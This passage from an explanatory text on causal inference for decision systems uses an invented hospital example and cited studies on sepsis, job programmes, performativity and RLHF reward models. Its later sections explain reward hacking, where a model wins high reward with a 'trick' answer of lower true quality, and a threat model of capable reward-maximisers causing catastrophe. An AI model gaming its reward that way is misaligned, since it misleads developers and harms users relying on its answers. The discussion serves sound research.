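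The analyst should also check the policy on records that were not used to choose it. Suppose someone compares 20 equally good policies, and each estimate has an independent error of 1.3 points. The top-scoring policy will look about 2.5 points better than it is, just by luck.

Neither precaution helps with hidden confounding, such as frailty missing from the files.

### A learned rule for septic shock

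In septic shock, an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually give norepinephrine to raise it and may add a second drug, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. In the OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a rule for the timing. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the rule favoured adding vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had waited until 0.37.

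Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, use the study to show clinicians how to read such results. The study included more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) if doctors had followed the rule. This figure comes entirely from off-policy evaluation, because nobody has treated patients by the rule.

The study reports an E-value of 1.46, a measure of how much hidden confounding it would take to explain the result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

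E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

When the outcome is common, analysts often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio, which is 0.9 here. The inverse is 1.11, for which the formula gives 1.46. A hidden factor that made both vasopressin and death 1.46 times as likely could therefore account for the whole benefit. Frailty in the invented hospital has far stronger effects, making a call eight times as likely and readmission without a call six times as likely. Murray and colleagues note that the OVISS data lacked several important factors, including which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection.

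The researchers also tested the rule on three outside datasets. These tests are good evidence that the rule doesn't depend on the quirks of one hospital system, but weaker evidence against confounding, because doctors elsewhere probably react to the same unrecorded signs.

The software was optimised for a score that lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 each time a patient's norepinephrine dose fell, so about 20 reductions could cancel out a death. Murray and colleagues recommend checking whether the projected benefit remains when these small rewards can never outweigh a death. They also object to the simple rules the study compared with the software, such as starting vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose is above 0.7. According to guidelines, some doctors start it at 0.25 to 0.5, so a rule in that range would have been a fairer comparison.

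Randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs have found a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. This is a good reason to be cautious about OVISS, but it doesn't refute it, because better timing might help more than the drug does on average. The VASSPR trial should provide better evidence. It will test whether starting vasopressin earlier is better, though not the learned rule itself. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial, whole hospitals are assigned to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4, and doctors may depart from this for individual patients.

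### Trials that include the staff

A trial of a whole system gives some staff the software and lets them use it as they choose. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, report on the large pilot in which Swiss caseworkers ignored recommendations for jobseekers. In 2005, they randomly gave 146 caseworkers in 21 employment offices access to the software and 137 no access. For each client, the software predicted months of stable work over the next year under each of six to eight options. For one client, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with computer training and 2.7 with a job-search course.

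The researchers randomised caseworkers because a caseworker who saw predictions for only some clients might apply what she had learned to the others. They then tracked the steps by which the software could have helped. Caseworkers looked at the predictions for only 37% of the clients in the treatment group, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. Within 90 days, 12% of the clients in each group had received the option with the best prediction. The researchers had calculated predictions for the control group but shown them to nobody.

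The predictions might still have had an effect when caseworkers read them. Because access was random, the researchers could estimate that effect by dividing the difference between the two groups by the share of clients whose predictions a caseworker viewed, as in the example of the failed phone line. The difference was about zero, so the estimated effect was too. The trial therefore couldn't show whether the recommendations were good.

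Behncke and colleagues suggest that the caseworkers trusted their own judgment more than the recommendations or feared losing their autonomy. They may also have had different goals. In a survey, about 40% of Swiss caseworkers said their main aim for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation, and 25% chose a rapid return to work, which is the first priority under Swiss law. The researchers propose paying caseworkers to follow the recommendations during a pilot. This would test the recommendations well, but it wouldn't show what happens when the payments stop.

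The control group was essential to this result, because staff often make the same choices as software they have never seen. In group B, last year's nurses made the same choice as the new policy for 86% of patients. A manager who found 86% agreement after release might think the nurses were following the policy when they were ignoring it. Monitoring how much decisions differ between staff with and without the software is more informative. For the hospital, this means checking whether nurses with the list call all the frail patients or still only 80% of them.

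Changes in decisions also show up much sooner than changes in outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 22.9% to 21.6%, a trial would need about 16,000 group B patients in each arm, and the hospital has only 1,000 a year. If nurses followed the list in only a third of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen differently, the trial would have to be nine times larger. A smaller trial could have nurses state their choice first and randomise only the patients on whom they and the policy disagree. That would test the policy's advice, but not whether nurses follow it.

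In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) found behaviour similar to the Swiss caseworkers' in an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet getting the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This protected applicants from arbitrary differences between models, but it also suggests that a better model would have changed few decisions.

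Operators shouldn't simply try to make staff follow recommendations, because overrides can help or harm. Lee and colleagues cite a study of child welfare screening in which workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They also cite a study of Kentucky's bail reform, in which judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. An operator can learn whether overrides help only by comparing outcomes, ideally in cases where it was random whether staff saw the recommendation.

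### Updating a model after its trial

Developers may retrain a model every few months, and they can't run a new trial each time. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use a trial of an earlier model to calculate a range for the effect of a new one. Besides requiring outcomes to lie between known limits, they make three main assumptions:

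- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
- People rely more on a model that performs better for the kind of case in front of them. This can only help when the prediction is correct and only hurt when it is wrong.
- If the model makes a neutral prediction, such as raising no alert, its performance elsewhere doesn't affect the outcome.

Suppose a trial gave doctors a model that detects pneumonia on X-rays, and 89.4% of 1,000 patients survived. A new model makes the same prediction for 900 of them, of whom 90% survived. Assuming doctors trust both models equally in those cases, survival in this group would stay at 90%. The new model corrects the old one's mistake for 60 patients, of whom 80% survived. Assuming a correction doesn't lower survival, between 80% and 100% of this group would survive. The new model makes a new mistake for the remaining 40 patients,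 of whom 90% survived. Assuming a new mistake doesn't raise survival, between 0% and 90% of this group would survive. Overall survival with the new model would therefore be between 85.8% and 90.6%. Under these assumptions, the new model could lower survival even though it is more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on data from a real trial of risk scores for bail decisions. The outcome was a score from 0 to 1, which was higher if the defendant appeared in court and lower if bail was required.

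| New system | Calculated range | True value | Width of range | Width under an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk scores, but alerts for 80% of defendants instead of 28% | 0.43 to 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| New risk scores, with alerts for 46% | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Both ranges contain the truth and are much narrower than before. But the system from the original trial has a true value of about 0.70 in the simulation, so neither range shows that the new system is an improvement.

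Trial data can contradict the assumptions. For instance, if patients did better when the model was wrong than when another model was right about the same kind of patient, the first assumption would be false. Passing such a check doesn't prove that the assumption is true, especially for models that nobody has tried.

The method also needs the correct answer for everyone in the trial and assumes that predictions don't change it. This assumption suits diagnosis, because predicting pneumonia doesn't change whether a patient has it, but it suits the hospital's calls much less well, because they change who returns. The hospital could define the correct answer as whether a patient would return without a call, but it would then know the answer only for patients it didn't call.

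### New places and periods

Suppose the trial goes well and a second hospital wants to copy the policy. Bareinboim and Pearl's transportability theory gives conditions under which results from one setting apply in another. The analyst marks every variable in the causal diagram that may arise differently at the second hospital, then works out whether the trial results and some data from that hospital are enough to determine the policy's effect there.

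If the hospitals differ only in how many patients are frail, the answer is a weighted average:

effect at the new hospital = Σ P*(x) × effect among patients with features x

Here P*(x) is the share of the new hospital's patients with features x. If only 10% are frail, calling everyone would lower readmission by 0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.5 points, compared with 12 at the first hospital. It wouldn't matter if the new hospital's nurses used to choose patients differently, because the formula doesn't use their past choices.

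The formula fails if the second hospital already sends someone to visit frail patients at home, because a call might then add very little. The visits affect readmission itself, so no reweighting of the first hospital's results will account for them. The second hospital would need its own evidence on how calls affect readmission.

The same problems arise over time within one hospital. A change in the mix of patients shows up in the share who are frail, but a change in the effect of the calls is harder to see. If 50% of frail patients who get calls return instead of the expected 39%, they may be sicker than before, or the calls may have stopped working. To tell the difference, the hospital has to monitor the gap in return rates between patients who get calls and a randomly chosen group who don't.

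If the hospital formed such a group by not calling 40 of its 400 frail patients and gave their calls to robust patients, it would expect 6 more readmissions a year. After one year, the estimated effect would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The hospital would notice if the 21-point benefit had disappeared, but probably not if it had fallen to 15 points.

### What a robust agent must have learned

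Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that, for a certain kind of decision, an agent that adapts well enough to new settings must have learned a causal model, whether or not its designers intended this.

"Robust agents learn causal world models" represents a change of setting as a local intervention, which changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value. A mixture applies different interventions with stated probabilities. The paper's main theorem is that, for almost all decision problems that meet its assumptions, one can work out the causal model from the agent's optimal policies under all such mixtures. The model includes the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences utility.

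The umbrella example shows the idea behind the proof. An umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 10%. Suppose the natural chance of rain is p, and something prevents all rain with probability q, making the chance of rain (1 − q) × p. If an optimal agent stops carrying its umbrella once q passes two-thirds, p must be 30%, because a third of 30% is 10%. If someone forces a barometer to read "rain" and the agent's decision doesn't change, the agent has correctly treated the barometer as a sign of rain, not a cause. An observer can recover the whole model by finding the points at which the agent's choice switches.

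The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine utility, just as an umbrella doesn't affect the rain.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe.
- The variables have finitely many values and include all common causes, and the utility function is known.

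"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how uncertain the outcome is without changing its average. Under a second theorem, if an imperfect agent has small regret in every setting, one can recover an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these changes.

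The same data can often arise whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. If the two cases require different decisions after the distribution shifts, no algorithm can learn to handle both from those data alone. This is a strong argument that no training method can avoid the limits of identification.

But the result doesn't cover the hospital, because a call affects readmission. It also requires the agent to succeed under a very large set of changes, while a hospital may face only a few. And it concerns what an agent has learned, so it doesn't show that developers must write a causal specification. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals. The paper also proves that an optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn how likely each outcome of its actions is.

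### Systems that change their own data

Performativity is a change that the system itself causes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) introduces it with the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, so the prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss, a measure of the model's error. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues distinguished two goals:

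- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on the data that its own release produces. Retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when each candidate is judged on the data that its own release would produce.

Developers can find a stable model by releasing one, collecting new data and retraining until the model stops changing, but the result may not be optimal. Suppose the bank predicts the same default risk θ for a group of similar applicants, and the actual default rate is 10% + θ/2. If the bank starts by predicting 10%, then 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The predictions approach 20%, where they are perfectly calibrated and retraining no longer changes them. The average squared error is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bank had predicted zero risk, only 10% would have defaulted,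 half as many as under the stable model, and the error would have been 0.10.

Retraining could also keep the hospital calling the wrong group. Suppose the hospital retrains a risk model every year and gives all 1,000 calls to the group with the highest recorded risk. It calls group C, whose readmission rate falls from 60% to 57%. The retrained model predicts 57%, which is still the highest, so the nurses call group C again. The model is stable, but 970 patients return, compared with 880 if the nurses called group B. In this case the stable model is also performatively optimal for squared error, so the problem is that the hospital is optimising forecasts when it wants fewer readmissions.

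Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, describe a tension between forecasting outcomes and steering them. They point out that finding an optimal model can require trying every candidate if nothing limits how the world responds to the model. The problem becomes much easier if a decision about a person affects only that person's outcome and not the features of the people who arrive. Developers can then randomise decisions and learn the chance of each outcome for every combination of features and decision. Kim and Perdomo's method produces one predictor that supports good decisions for many objectives.

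For the hospital, those chances are the averages of Y(0) and Y(1) for each kind of patient. A causal specification already accounts for this form of performativity, because the change that the system causes is the treatment effect. The specification doesn't account for people who change their records in response to the policy.

The bank should monitor default rates among similar applicants to whom it offers different interest rates at random. The hospital should monitor total readmissions under its current policy and an alternative, for example by choosing the policy at random each month. Checking forecast errors won't identify a bad stable model, because its predictions match the data, and a model with a good AUC can still cause harm.

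### Calling a few patients and calling everyone

An effect measured on a few patients may not hold for many, because patients can compete for the same resources. Suppose that calls to frail patients work only by getting them an appointment with their own doctor, and that local clinics have 200 spare appointments. When the hospital calls 100 frail patients in a trial, everyone who wants an appointment gets one, and readmission falls by 21 points. If the hospital then calls all 400, only half can get an appointment. The average effect falls to 10.5 points, and the calls prevent 42 readmissions instead of 84.

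If the clinics had no spare appointments, patients who were called would only displace others who needed care just as much, and the calls would prevent nothing overall. A trial could still find a large difference between the called group and the control group, partly because the trial had harmed the control group.

Behncke and colleagues say that choosing the best programme separately for each jobseeker requires, among other conditions, that there are enough places and that one jobseeker's programme does not affect another's prospects. If everyone went on the same computer course, for example, there might not be enough places, or enough office jobs afterwards.

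To detect interference, the hospital should monitor whether readmissions among uncalled patients rise as nurses make more calls. Waiting times for appointments might give an earlier warning. In a trial, the hospital could randomise both the share of patients called in each district and which patients get the calls. If the effect is smaller where the share is larger, the hospital shouldn't expect the result of a small trial to hold when it calls everyone.

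Some decisions are about how to group people. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, study which pupils a teacher should seat together. A class of 20 can be split into pairs in more than 650 million ways, so past data contain almost none of the possible seating plans and overlap fails badly. Chen and You instead model how sitting together affects friendships and how friendships affect the outcome, which lets them predict results for seating plans that nobody has tried.

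One study used data from randomised seating in Hungarian classrooms to predict the effects of different seating rules. A rule that maximised the number of friendships was predicted to give lower-achieving pupils fewer high-achieving friends than random seating would. A rule designed to give them more high-achieving friends was predicted to increase both those friendships and the total number of friendships. These gains depend on the models being right, which a teacher could check only by trying the seating plans.

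### Staff who record patients as frail

People may also change what they record once they know how the policy works. Fybish and Susnjak describe patients who exaggerate their symptoms at discharge so that the hospital will classify them as high-risk and give them more follow-up care. Staff can do the same on a patient's behalf, often with good intentions.

Suppose ward nurses learn that only frail patients in group B get calls, and they record 300 robust patients as frail. The list now has 700 names for 400 calls. If the hospital chooses from the list at random, about 229 calls go to frail patients and 171 to robust ones. These calls prevent 229 × 0.21 + 171 × 0.06 ≈ 58 readmissions.

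| Group B | Accurate records | 300 robust patients recorded as frail |
|---|---|---|
| Share recorded as frail | 40% | 70% |
| Frail patients who get a call | 400 | about 229 |
| Readmission among called patients | 39% | 24% |
| Readmissions prevented | 84 | about 58 |
| Patients who return | 216 | about 242 |

The original causal assumptions can all remain true. A call still lowers readmission by 21 points for frail patients and 6 points for robust ones, but "frail" in the files no longer means what it did when the hospital estimated those effects.

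The readmission rate of called patients fell from 39% to 24%, so a manager who monitored only those patients would wrongly think the policy had improved. The rise in the share recorded as frail is a better warning, although it could also mean that the hospital had started to admit sicker people. The manager can tell false records from sicker patients by checking the readmission rate of uncalled patients on the list. If these patients are really frail, about 60% of them should be readmitted, compared with about 39% if the records are false.

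The hospital could confirm this by asking a doctor who has no stake in the calls to assess a random sample of patients on the list. It could also rank patients by features that are harder to exaggerate, such as previous admissions, though these may predict the benefit of a call less well than an honest assessment of frailty.

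## Rewards learned from human preferences

So far the hospital has had a recorded outcome to optimise, readmission. Developers of language models usually have no record of whether an answer was good, so they estimate the optimisation target itself, often from people's choices between answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to answer questions that patients send in after discharge. RLHF would take three steps:

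1. Raters see a question with two answers from the model and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score individual answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices.
3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from how it wrote before.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ on question x:

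chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so the choices can't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

### Choices as causal data

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes preference learning in causal terms. The question and the two answers are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. Each rater has a potential choice for every pair of answers she could have seen, but the data contain her choices only for the pairs she saw. The causal estimand is the average choice for any question and any pair of answers, including answers that no model has written yet. RLHF depends on this average because it changes the answers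 and then relies on the reward model to predict what raters would think of the new ones.

A feature of an answer can accompany raters' approval without causing it. Suppose raters care only about whether an answer is complete, and in the data every complete answer is long and every incomplete one is short. A reward for length and a reward for completeness then fit the raters' choices equally well. The two rewards differ only on answers that are not in the data, such as long answers that leave out the main point, and RLHF may teach the language model to write answers like these.

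Length could also be a real cause of approval, for example if raters take a long answer as a sign of effort. The hospital could test this by randomly showing raters longer or shorter versions of answers with the same content. If raters approve of the longer versions more, a correct model of approval has to score longer answers higher, even if the hospital thinks length shouldn't count.

### Five assumptions about raters

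Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list assumptions that would let a reward model predict choices between new answers.

| Assumption | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the rater's potential choice for the pair she saw | The choice also depends on which answer was on the left |
| Unconfoundedness | Raters' potential choices are unrelated to which questions and answers they saw | People rate answers to questions they wrote themselves |
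| Positivity | Every question and pair of answers had some chance of appearing | No dataset can cover every possible text |
| Latent sufficiency | A limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the reward | The set leaves out something raters care about |
| Latent positivity | Every combination of those features had some chance of appearing | Complete answers are rarely short |

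The last two assumptions replace positivity, which is unrealistic for raw text. If they hold, the reward model can score a new answer using old answers with the same features. The five assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker conditions may be enough when data come from several settings.

Answer position is the easiest problem to fix. If the software always put the new model's answers on the left, a preference for the left would look like a preference for the new model. Randomising the order would prevent this.

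Confounding is harder to remove because users often write the questions themselves. Suppose half of the chatbot's users are clinicians and half are patients. When offered a technical answer and a plain one, 80% of clinicians choose the technical answer and 80% of patients choose the plain one. If clinicians ask 90% of the questions about drug interactions, technical answers win 74% of those comparisons (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%). The reward model learns to favour technical answers to such questions, and a patient who asks one gets an answer that most patients would have rejected. If the hospital had assigned questions to raters at random, technical answers would have won 50% of the comparisons.

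Recording who each rater is would solve this only if some patients had rated answers about drug interactions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens without such overlap. They used a dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, mostly on different kinds of prompt. Earlier researchers had added artificial labels for which answer in each pair was better by the other aim. When each aim appeared with only one kind of prompt in the training data, all three reward models were right less than 55% of the time on the missing combinations, barely better than guessing.

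Mixing the prompts helped every model. Using a shared summary of the text with a separate score for each aim helped further, as did training that summary to contain no clue about the rater's aim. The models were given each rater's aim, which real datasets seldom record.

Correlated features cause problems even when every combination of them occurs. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculated choices from a known reward that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data, then tested the reward models on new answers with either the same correlation or a negative one.

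| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. A developer who tested on held-out data would see an accuracy of about 68% and no sign of the problem.

Even with random questions and perfect overlap, a single reward has to represent the preferences of raters who disagree. If 60% of patients slightly prefer short answers and 40% badly need detailed ones, short answers win most comparisons, because each choice counts once however much it matters to the rater. The hospital could estimate a separate reward for each kind of patient, but it would still have to decide whose preferences to follow when everyone gets the same answer.

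### Building causes into the reward model

Changing one feature at a time is one way to separate causes from features that merely accompany them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Crome that does this with a language model. The language model lists features that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of those features. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

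The training data also includes pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question, to weaken the influence of everything else. Both answers are useless for that question, so the reward model learns to score them equally, even if one is longer or better formatted. Nobody has to list the misleading features in advance.

RewardBench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. Crome raised average accuracy on it by up to 5.4% over the baselines, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. This accuracy measures agreement with the benchmark's labels, which are another proxy. Srivastava and colleagues also report consistent gains when the reward model selected the best of several answers, including on GSM8K, a set of maths problems with known solutions. Those results are closer to a measure of true quality.

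Crome alters answers and trains the reward model on the new versions, which no rater sees. It labels them on the assumption that true quality depends only on a list of features written by a language model. The reward model therefore learns a particular view of quality, which may be better than the raters' own but which the operator has to justify.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, which splits the model's internal summary of a question and answer into a "causal" and a "non-causal" part and calculates the reward only from the causal part. A second network is trained to predict raters' choices from the non-causal part, and the training alters that part until the network fails. A further penalty is meant to limit unneeded information in the causal part.

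They compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two others, GoalRM and InfoRM, which are also designed to filter out irrelevant features. On maths problems they could check the final answers, so they measured true quality, insofar as the goal is a correct final answer. The table gives results for five sets of problems from outside the training data.

| Reward model | Pairs of answers ranked correctly | Problems solved after RLHF |
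|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM did best, but its lead over GoalRM in problems solved was only about one point. Open-ended dialogue had no correct answers to check against, so another language model, Qwen3-Max, compared the responses. On prompts like those in training, it rated the CausalRM-trained model's response better than the standard model's in 54.8% of cases and worse in 12.1%. These ratings come from a single AI judge, which may share some of the reward models' weaknesses.

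CausalRM also cannot guarantee that the features it treats as causal do cause choices. It sorts features by whether they predict choices, without changing an answer to see whether the choice changes. If length predicts choices in the training data, the second network will push length out of the non-causal part, and length may end up in the part that determines the reward.

Even so, the method resisted a misleading feature in one test. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They tested the reward models on answers where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on the original data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. The penalty on unnecessary information may explain this, since the phrase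 adds little once a model can recognise a good answer. The penalty might not protect against a feature that raters do reward.

### Small errors and strong optimisation

InfoRM ranked pairs of answers almost as well as the standard reward model, but after RLHF with InfoRM, the language model solved far fewer problems than before. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing the task better. A test on pairs measures the reward model's average error on existing answers, whereas RLHF makes high-scoring answers more common, including those whose high scores are errors.

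Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows how this works with a small example. If λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the best policy under RLHF is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(reward / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The model in the example can give three answers, called good, fair and trick. The reward is 0.6 times the true chance that an answer is acceptable, plus 0.4 times a spurious score for something that doesn't matter.

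| Answer | Original probability | True chance of being acceptable | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 60% | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward would pass most tests. Among the original model's answers, its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88, and it ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different answers correctly. Its only mistakes involve the trick answer, which is rare. Applying the formula with smaller and smaller values of λ gives:

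| λ | Average reward | Share of trick answers | Answers that are truly acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.55 | 2% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 7% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 23% | 78% |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 69% | 55% |
| Close to 0 | 0.64 | 100% | 40% |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Once the fair answers are gone, further optimisation can raise the reward only by replacing good answers with the trick. The trick's reward is only 0.02 higher than the good answer's, but at λ = 0.005 the formula multiplies its probability relative to the good answer by e⁴, or about 55.

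The reward rises throughout the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would not know when to stop. Finding the best λ requires a separate measure of true acceptability, which Yang and colleagues could get for maths problems.

Gans also proves that if the reward equals true acceptability and the operator's goal doesn't change, RLHF never makes the average result worse. The harm in the example comes from the error in the reward, which matters more as optimisation gets stronger.

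When goals may change, Gans favours keeping the original model and using a separate score to choose among several drafts. This makes the criteria easier to change later, but choosing among drafts is also a form of optimisation. With the reward above, picking the best of 4 drafts would select the trick 8% of the time, and 84% of the chosen answers would be acceptable. Picking the best of 100 would select the trick 87% of the time, and only 47% of the chosen answers would be acceptable.

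Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend this concern to systems much more capable than people. Their argument has four main premises:

- The system pursues a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and not on how it brings them about.
- It knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected reward.
- Nearly all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to its designers, while the world as it is now is worth much more.
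- The reward contains far less information about the designers' preferences than a safe reward would need.

Under such conditions, they argue, a sufficiently capable system will tend to cause a catastrophe, which they define as a result below a safety threshold. This threshold lies between what an ignorant policy would achieve and the much worse result of skilfully pursuing an arbitrary goal. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

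The premise about information is the most relevant to preference data. Marklund and colleagues show that designers must supply at least as many bits of information as the reward shares with their true preferences, and argue that a safe reward would require impractically many. More comparisons would add bits, but designers would need enough to rule out every harmful outcome that a very capable system could reach.

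The premises that the reward is fixed and that optimisation is nearly perfect are easier to dispute. Developers can change a reward when they notice a problem, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this typically works and that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless. RLHF also penalises departures from the original model, whereas the system in their argument maximises its reward without such a penalty. A large enough λ might therefore keep a model out of the dangerous range. This fits their conclusion that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount would avoid catastrophe and produce valuable results. But the right amount may be hard to identify, and a competitor may choose a smaller λ.

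### Approval and recovery

A causal specification of rater behaviour would describe who the raters are, how each question reached them, which features of an answer may affect their choice, and why the data cover enough combinations of those features. If its assumptions hold, the reward model estimates how much these raters would approve of a new answer. The hospital could then avoid rewarding length just because good answers tend to be long, and avoid giving patients the answers that clinicians prefer.

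The hospital could not conclude that approval helps patients recover, because approval is still a proxy outcome. Suppose the hospital randomly adds a reassuring sentence to some answers, and patients choose the reassuring version 70% of the time. Reassurance then causes approval, and a correct causal reward model will reward it. But a patient with early signs of heart failure might feel reassured, stay at home and get worse. More comparisons would not reveal this, because the data record patients' choices but not what happened to them afterwards. To detect such harm, the hospital would have to randomly assign patients to answers from different models and compare readmissions and deaths.

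*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing the single reward with many separate requirements, each with its own test cases and a threshold for acceptable performance. Exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another, so friendly answers couldn't compensate for overlooking signs of heart failure. Developers train the model on some requirements and test it on others drawn at random from the same population.

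With enough of these tests, developers can estimate how much worse the model does on the whole population of requirements than on the ones it trained on. The simplest method in the paper needs about 3,500 newly drawn requirements and 70,000 examples to estimate this gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, on a scale where the worst violation counts as 1. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that capture people's intentions remains an open problem. If nobody at the hospital thinks to write a requirement about patients who need urgent care, the model could meet every requirement and still persuade those patients to stay at home.

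## Deciding whether the system should be used

Somebody eventually has to approve or refuse the system, for example the hospital's medical director. She probably won't repeat the analysis, but she can insist on a causal specification short enough to read at her desk. For the plan to call the 400 frail patients in group B, it might look like this:

| Entry | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a nurse phones a discharged patient, with 400 calls a year |
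| Population | Patients in group B, about 1,000 a year |
| Outcome | Readmission to any hospital within 30 days of discharge |
| Known gaps in the outcome | A death at home counts as a success, and so does a sick patient whom a nurse talks out of coming back |
| Estimand | Readmissions if nurses call the 400 frail patients, minus readmissions if they choose as they did last year |
| Estimate | 13 fewer a year (95% interval 3 to 23) |
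| Assumptions and grounds | See the next table |
| Sensitivity result | The gain could be zero if unrecorded factors changed the odds of a call by a factor of 1.35 |
| Trial plan | Nurses first write down whom they would call, and chance decides the cases where they and the list disagree |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Calls don't help in the trial, staff record robust patients as frail, or readmissions rise among patients who get no call |

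The estimand compares the list with the nurses' own choices because those will continue if the director refuses.

She should examine the sensitivity result most closely. Nurses called 80% of frail patients, and changing the odds by a factor of 1.35 would only raise that chance to 84% or lower it to 75%. In the worst case, the nurses skipped the frail patients whom a call would have helped least and phoned the robust patients whom it helped most. Good nurses would try to do that, so last year's records are weak evidence that the list would do better than they would.

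The trial would settle more. If a call really lowers readmission by 21 percentage points for the 80 frail patients whom nurses skip each year, the hospital would need to run the trial for a little over two years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### Stated and justified assumptions

An auditor will find the same four assumptions in almost every specification. These invented entries show the difference between stating one and defending it:

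| Assumption | Merely stated | With grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | "We adjusted for all relevant factors." | Nurses explained their choices for 30 pairs of patients with identical files. In 26 pairs the reason was their workload. In 4 it was that one patient lived alone, which the files now record. |
| Overlap | "Overlap holds." | Last year 80 frail patients got no call and 60 robust patients got one. |
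| Consistency | "The intervention is well defined." | Call logs show that nurses used the same script last year and spoke for about as long as the new plan allows. |
| No interference | "Patients are independent." | Local clinics had spare appointments every week last year. |

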